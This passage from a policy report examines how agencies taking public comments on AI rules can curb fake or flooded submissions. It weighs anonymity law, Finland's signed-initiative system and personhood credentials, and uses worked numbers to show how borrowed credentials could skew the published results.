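The best argument for this is that agencies sometimes need to know what real people think. Nina Mendelson, a law professor, made this argument in a statement attached to the Administrative Conference of the United States' 2021 recommendations. She described a Coast Guard plan to create zones for live-fire weapons practice in the Great Lakes. The Coast Guard thought the plan was justified and low-risk, but abandoned it after public resistance that serious consultation would have revealed earlier. Mendelson doesn't think agencies should count comments as votes,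 but she thinks a large number can be a sign that they should investigate. That sign is much less useful if one person could have sent all the comments.

She also points out that a commenter's identity can matter to the substance. A comment on accessible bathrooms means more if it comes from a wheelchair user. A hospital regulator would want to know whether a comment about an AI diagnostic tool came from a radiologist who uses it or from the company that sells it. Names also make it easier to hold people responsible. The Conference notes that filing under another person's name may already be a crime, but prosecutors must first identify who did it.

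One objection to requiring commenters to identify themselves rests on the First Amendment. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. It struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature, holding that freedom of speech includes the freedom to publish anonymously. An agency that refused to read unsigned comments would invite a similar challenge.

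Petitions have had less protection. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Court held that Washington State could generally disclose the names of people who had signed a referendum petition. It accepted that disclosure helped the state catch invalid signatures, but left room for exceptions where signers could show they were likely to face threats or reprisals. Those signatures had a legal effect, since enough valid ones would put a law to a public vote. Comments on a rule have no such effect, however many there are, so the government would find it harder to justify demanding names. Neither case settles whether an agency could verify commenters privately and publish their comments without names.

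The Paperwork Reduction Act is also an obstacle to stricter identity checks. Agencies normally need OMB's approval before they put the same questions to ten or more people. OMB's regulations exempt general requests for comment, but only if the agency doesn't make people supply more information about themselves than they need to identify themselves. An agency can therefore ask for a name under the exemption, but it would probably need OMB's approval to ask everyone for a passport number.

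Fear of retaliation is understandable in the grants docket. According to Marcum and Paine, the proposal would have given political considerations priority over peer review in awarding research grants. A scientist who objected was criticising the government that funded her laboratory, on a public website it could search. Keeping her name off the website wouldn't fully reassure her if the government still had it. A small software company might similarly worry about criticising the AI developer whose models it depends on.

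The last objection comes from the agency's duty to consider significant comments. Suppose an unsigned comment points out that a draft AI rule measures computing power in a way that would exempt the models it is meant to cover. The agency can check this by reading its own draft. If the agency refused to consider the comment because it was unsigned, it would publish a defective rule and might lose in court.

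The Conference advised that if an agency relies on a comment it knows to be falsely attributed, it should post an anonymised version and disclose that it relied on the comment.

Comments that report experience are different. If an anonymous filer claims that a hiring system rejected every applicant over 50 at her company, the agency cannot verify the claim from its own files. The agency could reasonably give her account less weight than a signed one, or treat it as a lead and look for other evidence. If she left contact details, it could also ask her to identify herself confidentially.

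Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wants agencies to act against fraudulent comments. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry (2026) writes that the group opposes any solution that would limit individuals' ability to comment or stop them from using AI to write or edit. She calls for technology to identify fakes but doesn't specify any. The available methods would struggle to meet both conditions.

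An agency can avoid much of this conflict by reading unsigned comments for their arguments but excluding them from any count of how many people support or oppose a rule. Otherwise an attacker could submit enough fake unsigned comments to outnumber the genuine ones in a small AI docket.

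## Proposals for digital identity and proof of personhood

An agency that leaves unsigned comments out of its totals excludes invented supporters, but it also excludes real people with good reason to hide their names. The strongest remedy researchers have proposed would let every real person take part once, either under their own name by logging in with an electronic identity, or anonymously with a personhood credential.

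### The case for a limit per person

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (August 2026), Schmitz, Hammond and Chan collected reports of AI swamping public offices. They found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, including court claims, freedom-of-information requests and public consultations. Most cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith.

Governments responded explicitly to AI use in 56 percent of the cases. In 21 cases they introduced their own AI tools, for example to analyse comments, and in 14 they added barriers. Fees and similar barriers are quick to introduce, but they deter poorer and less digitally confident people most, and they may not stop a determined attacker.

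Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity because it lets a service automatically limit how many requests each person makes. A login can also fill in details the government already holds, which makes honest applications easier. More than 100 jurisdictions have some digital identity system to build on. However, Schmitz and colleagues also list identity verification among the barriers governments have used to hold down demand, and they did not measure how well digital identity works against a flood of requests.

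Limiting each person to one submission would also not prevent long submissions. In 34 of the study's 84 cases, requests became longer or more complex but not more numerous. Some letters in German social court cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. A consultation that allows one submission per person would also need a length limit, or at least a required summary.

### Logging in under one's own name

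Finland's citizens' initiative site, Kansalaisaloite.fi, already requires voters to verify their identity before they sign a proposal for legislation. A proposal that gets 50,000 signatures within six months can go to parliament. Voters log in with an online bank ID, a mobile certificate or an identity card with a chip. The login identifies the voter, and the site must then check whether they have already signed.

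*Citizens' Initiatives Not So Private*, a blog post that examines the site's published code, explains how it can do this without storing identity numbers. The software feeds the initiative's number, the signatory's personal identity number and a secret key into a one-way function, H, whose output is hard to reverse:

mark = H(initiative, identity number, secret key)

If someone signs the same initiative twice, the function produces the same mark both times, and the database rejects the second signature. The function produces a different mark for each initiative, so the marks alone don't reveal what else a person has signed. The published code dates from 2019, and the live site may have changed since.

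Finnish officials then compare the signatures with the population register. According to International IDEA's *What forms of checks are undertaken to verify signatures?*, they check every signature, so Finland avoids the difficulty of detecting duplicates from a sample.

Large numbers of people sign initiatives even though they have to log in. Sitra's *Estonia processes citizens’ initiatives up to three times faster than Finland* cites a 2023 survey in which up to 60 percent of Finns said they had signed one. In 2021, the busiest year, initiatives collected almost 1.5 million signatures in a country of about 5.5 million people. *Citizens’ initiatives in Finland and Estonia* (Saar, Pekonen and colleagues, 2024) counts 1,511 initiatives by the end of 2023, of which 73 had reached parliament and seven had passed, some with amendments. Latvia's ManaBalss, where people also identify themselves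 with their bank login or an official e-signature, has more than 430,000 users in a population of 1.9 million, according to Innovation in Politics' *Digital Participation in Legislation in Latvia*.

The amount of abuse the login prevents is harder to measure, because someone without a valid login never reaches the form and leaves no fake signature to count. The European video game initiative, which Finns signed by typing in their own details, gives a rough idea of what happens without a login. Officials rejected 8.1 percent of the Finnish signatures, though many of those were probably honest mistakes. A login would prevent most typing errors and nearly all signatures from invented people. Finland enabled it for European initiatives only in April 2026 (European Citizens' Initiative, *21st EU country enables using electronic ID for signing ECIs*, 2026).

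The Finnish system is much weaker on privacy. Once officials confirm 50,000 signatures, the signatories' names become public. According to the blog post, which is hostile to the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat, the paper's journalists phoned people who had supported controversial initiatives and published their photographs and employers. The code also stored each person's name, birth date and municipality beside the mark. These details were encrypted, but anyone with the database and the decryption key could look up everything a person had signed. An engineer who wants to criticise her employer in a consultation on AI would have good reason to avoid such a site.

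### Taking part once without a name

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way to limit each person's entries without finding out who the person is. They leave the choice of cryptography open. In one common design, the tenant who wants to comment on automated rental screening would go through these steps:

1. She shows an issuer, perhaps the tax office, that she is a real person who has not already had a credential from it. Her phone creates a long random secret, and the issuer certifies the secret without seeing it.
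2. When she submits her comment, her phone sends the consultation site a zero-knowledge proof, which is mathematical evidence that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In this case the statement is that she holds a valid credential.
3. Her phone also sends a pseudonym made from the secret and the name of the consultation. The proof covers this calculation too, so she can't make up a pseudonym.
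4. If she tries to comment again, her phone produces the same pseudonym. The site can refuse the second entry or treat it as a correction to the first.

The pseudonym comes from a formula much like the Finnish one:

pseudonym = H(secret, consultation)

The important difference is who knows the function's inputs. The Finnish site receives the identity number and holds the key. Finnish identity numbers contain the holder's birth date, so only about 33 million are possible for people born in the past hundred years. Anyone with the key could run them all through the function and match the results to the marks. The tenant's secret never leaves her phone and is far too long to guess, so the tax office and the consultation site could not connect her credential to her comment even if they compared their records.

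Adler and colleagues describe a system in which each person has a separate pseudonym for each service. For consultations, a separate pseudonym for each docket would be safer. If Regulations.gov gave a commenter a single pseudonym for all its dockets, anyone could read all her comments together, and a few mentions of her town, job and illness might be enough to identify her.

A credential addresses two of the four questions set out at the start of the report: whether the sender is human and whether she is counted only once. It doesn't show that the name under the comment is hers or, if the consultation restricts who can take part, that she is eligible. Someone with a valid credential could still submit one comment under the name of a famous AI researcher. An eID login would expose this because the site would receive the sender's real name.

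### Fifty borrowed credentials

People can lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", in which people pass the personhood check and then hand their access to bots.

Suppose 1,000 real people respond to a consultation and 200 of them support a proposal. An attacker who wants to raise that figure can generate unlimited text and has borrowed the credentials of 50 other people who would not have taken part. The attacker sends 9,000 fakes if there is no limit on entries, but can send only 50 if each credential allows one entry.

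| | No limit | One entry per credential |
|---|---|---|
| Fake entries | 9,000 | 50 |
| Total entries | 10,000 | 1,050 |
| Published support (really 20%) | 92% | 23.8% |
| Time to read the fakes, at three minutes each | 450 hours | 2.5 hours |

The attacker didn't need nearly so many without the limit, since 600 fakes would have brought support to half. With it, a majority is out of reach. In general, if a share p of N real people support an option, b borrowed credentials can raise the published share by at most

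b(1 − p) / (N + b)

which is 3.8 percentage points here. That is a great improvement, but it would not protect a close result. In the British vaping consultation, the two sides of the question about specialist shops were 2.4 points apart. A gap of that size among 1,000 people is only 24 responses, and 50 borrowed credentials would reverse it. In the AI docket with 95 genuine comments, 50 fakes would make up more than a third of the total.

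The result also depends on how many issuers the site accepts. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential, so that no single body controls who can take part. But if a site accepts three issuers and the 50 lenders have a credential from each, the attacker gets 150 entries and support rises to 30.4 percent. An organiser who plans to publish percentages therefore has a reason to accept only one issuer, which would then control who can take part.

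If people rent out their credentials for $20 each, outnumbering the 95 genuine comments would cost $1,920, which is ten times the price in the earlier example but still a small sum for a company. Perhaps a better deterrent is that the attacker, who could open 96 mailboxes alone, would have to recruit 96 people, any of whom might talk to a journalist.

People's willingness to lend a credential probably depends on what else it gives access to. A Finnish bank ID also gives access to the holder's bank account, so lending it to a stranger would be reckless. People would lend a credential much more readily if it were useful only for sending comments. Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire or require regular re-authentication. This would help against theft, but less against willing lenders, who can pass the check themselves and then lend the credential again.

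Strong privacy makes it harder to detect people lending their credentials. The same 50 people could lend theirs to an attacker in every consultation, and nobody could notice, because their pseudonyms would be different each time. Someone whose credential has been stolen might find out only when a site tells her that she has already commented.

### The EU's wallet is late

The EU Digital Identity Wallet is a phone app that could bring verified logins to many more consultations. Every member state was supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 had launched theirs.

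By early December, a senior Latvian official thought practically no country would meet the deadline. He said the European Commission was still working on certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). He may have been using a stricter standard than Euronews, which would explain why he did not mention the three countries. An organiser planning a consultation on AI for early 2027 can't count on most respondents having a wallet.

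Once the wallets arrive, they won't necessarily work as personhood credentials. EU law requires them to support pseudonyms, but a pseudonym limits entries only if each person can have just one per consultation. If users can delete one and create another, an attacker can make repeated submissions from the same wallet. The organiser could request an identity number from the wallet, but that would make it an ordinary eID login, with the same loss of anonymity. Governments would have to add the one-per-person guarantee deliberately. Adler and colleagues suggest building personhood credentials on top of existing ones such as digital driving licences, and the wallet would be an obvious place to try this.

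### People without the right documents

Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Most of these people live outside the countries whose AI consultations this report has described, but those countries also have refugees, homeless people and others whose papers are missing or out of date.

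Excluding people can distort a result as badly as fraud. Suppose the proposal in the example would let welfare offices use AI to decide whom to investigate. People without documents might well be more likely to oppose it. If a compulsory login keeps out 160 of the 800 opponents, published support rises from 20 to 23.8 percent, the same increase the attacker achieved with 50 borrowed credentials. The agency would also lose their accounts of how such systems affect people with incomplete records.

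Giving everyone an identity document would not be enough. In Estonia, where digital identity is compulsory, people aged 65 and over make up about a fifth of the population, but they provided nearly 4 percent of the signatures on the national petition site, according to Baltic News' *314,000 signatures collected for petitions via Rahvaalgatus.ee platform last year*. Lack of an eID can't be the main reason for this gap. The figure doesn't prove that the login put older people off, though, because some may care less about online petitions.

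An alternative to online identity checks helps if people can rely on it. According to Suomi.fi's *Supporting a citizens’ initiative*, Finns can sign initiatives on paper only if the organiser chooses to collect paper signatures. A public body running a consultation could guarantee a postal address or a library desk where staff help people respond. That would let in some fake submissions, but sending thousands of letters or visiting hundreds of libraries is much more work than running a script.

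Optional verification, suggested earlier along with separate results for each group, tends to become compulsory in practice. Adler and colleagues argue that if trustworthy AI agents can easily prove they act for a real person, others will distrust any agent that doesn't. They also worry that readers would discount what unverified people say or treat it as disinformation. An official who sees 900 verified responses and 100 unverified ones may be tempted to skip the unverified ones. The organiser would have to require staff to read both groups for their arguments, and perhaps hide the labels until they had done so.

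### What the issuer can learn and do

With an ordinary eID login, the organiser learns the respondent's name and the login provider may learn which site she visited. A well-designed personhood credential prevents both, but it can't make her anonymous by itself. The site still receives her IP address and could recognise her browser. Her comment may also identify her, for example if she says she is the only radiologist at a small hospital. Few respondents could check the cryptography themselves, and Adler and colleagues note that people may hold back if they fear being traced, even when the cryptography works.

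Issuers would also have power over who can speak. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics, or an issuer could create extra credentials for people who don't exist. This is especially worrying when the government that issues the credentials also runs the consultation. A ministry that wanted to show support for its own AI policy could invent 600 credentials, all of which would pass the check, and raise support in the example from 20 percent to half.

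Anonymity would make that fraud difficult to expose. Researchers uncovered many of the false comments in the net neutrality docket by writing to the people named on them, which they could not do if the comments were pseudonymous. Adler and colleagues suggest independent audits of issuers. An auditor could compare the number of credentials with the number of eligible people and check a sample of enrolments. The issuer would have to keep some enrolment records for this, although keeping fewer would better protect privacy.

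### Companies and foreigners

One entry per person is a poor rule for organisations. A trade association might represent 2,000 firms, and a research institute's response might contain a year's work. An employee's personal credential would show that a human sent her company's response, but not that the company had authorised it. The EU wallet is meant for businesses as well as residents, so it might eventually let a company prove its identity. Either way, organisers should count organisations separately from individuals.

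A large company can also ask 5,000 employees to respond individually. If each agrees, every response is genuine and no personhood check should stop it. Officials might still want to know that the respondents all work for the same firm. A disclosure question could reveal this if people answered honestly.

Foreign experts are easier to include with personhood credentials than with national eIDs, because a site could accept credentials from issuers in other countries. The computer scientist in Toronto could use a Canadian one. But each new issuer lets some people submit an extra response and adds another organisation that might be careless or corrupt. If a foreign issuer sells credentials to anyone who pays, its customers can flood a consultation in another country. The organiser could limit the damage by counting foreign responses separately.

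### When a verified person hasn't read the text

None of these systems shows that the sender has read the comment. The tenant could ask a chatbot for a letter and submit it with her credential without reading it. Adler and colleagues accept that someone may hand a verified account to an AI, and say that this would be hard for a site to detect after sign-up.

Such a comment isn't necessarily fake, since people also sign petitions after reading only the headline. If the tenant asked for a letter opposing automated screening and chose to send the result, she has expressed a real opinion, even if she couldn't defend every point in it. The agency can reasonably count her as an opponent. It should be more careful with the letter's factual claims, because it's possible that nobody has checked them.

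A personhood credential could also make honest use of AI easier. Adler and colleagues propose letting people use it to vouch for an AI agent that acts for them. A blind man who dictates his comment to an agent could then pass a check meant to keep out bots, while an operator with 5,000 agents and one credential could still submit only one comment.

Showing people the whole text before they approve it would also help, but many will approve it without reading it. The pseudonym is more useful after the submission is made. If an official wants to know where a figure came from, the site can post a question that only the pseudonym's holder can open and answer. The tenant could explain what happened when she applied for a flat, or admit that the chatbot supplied the figure, without giving her name.
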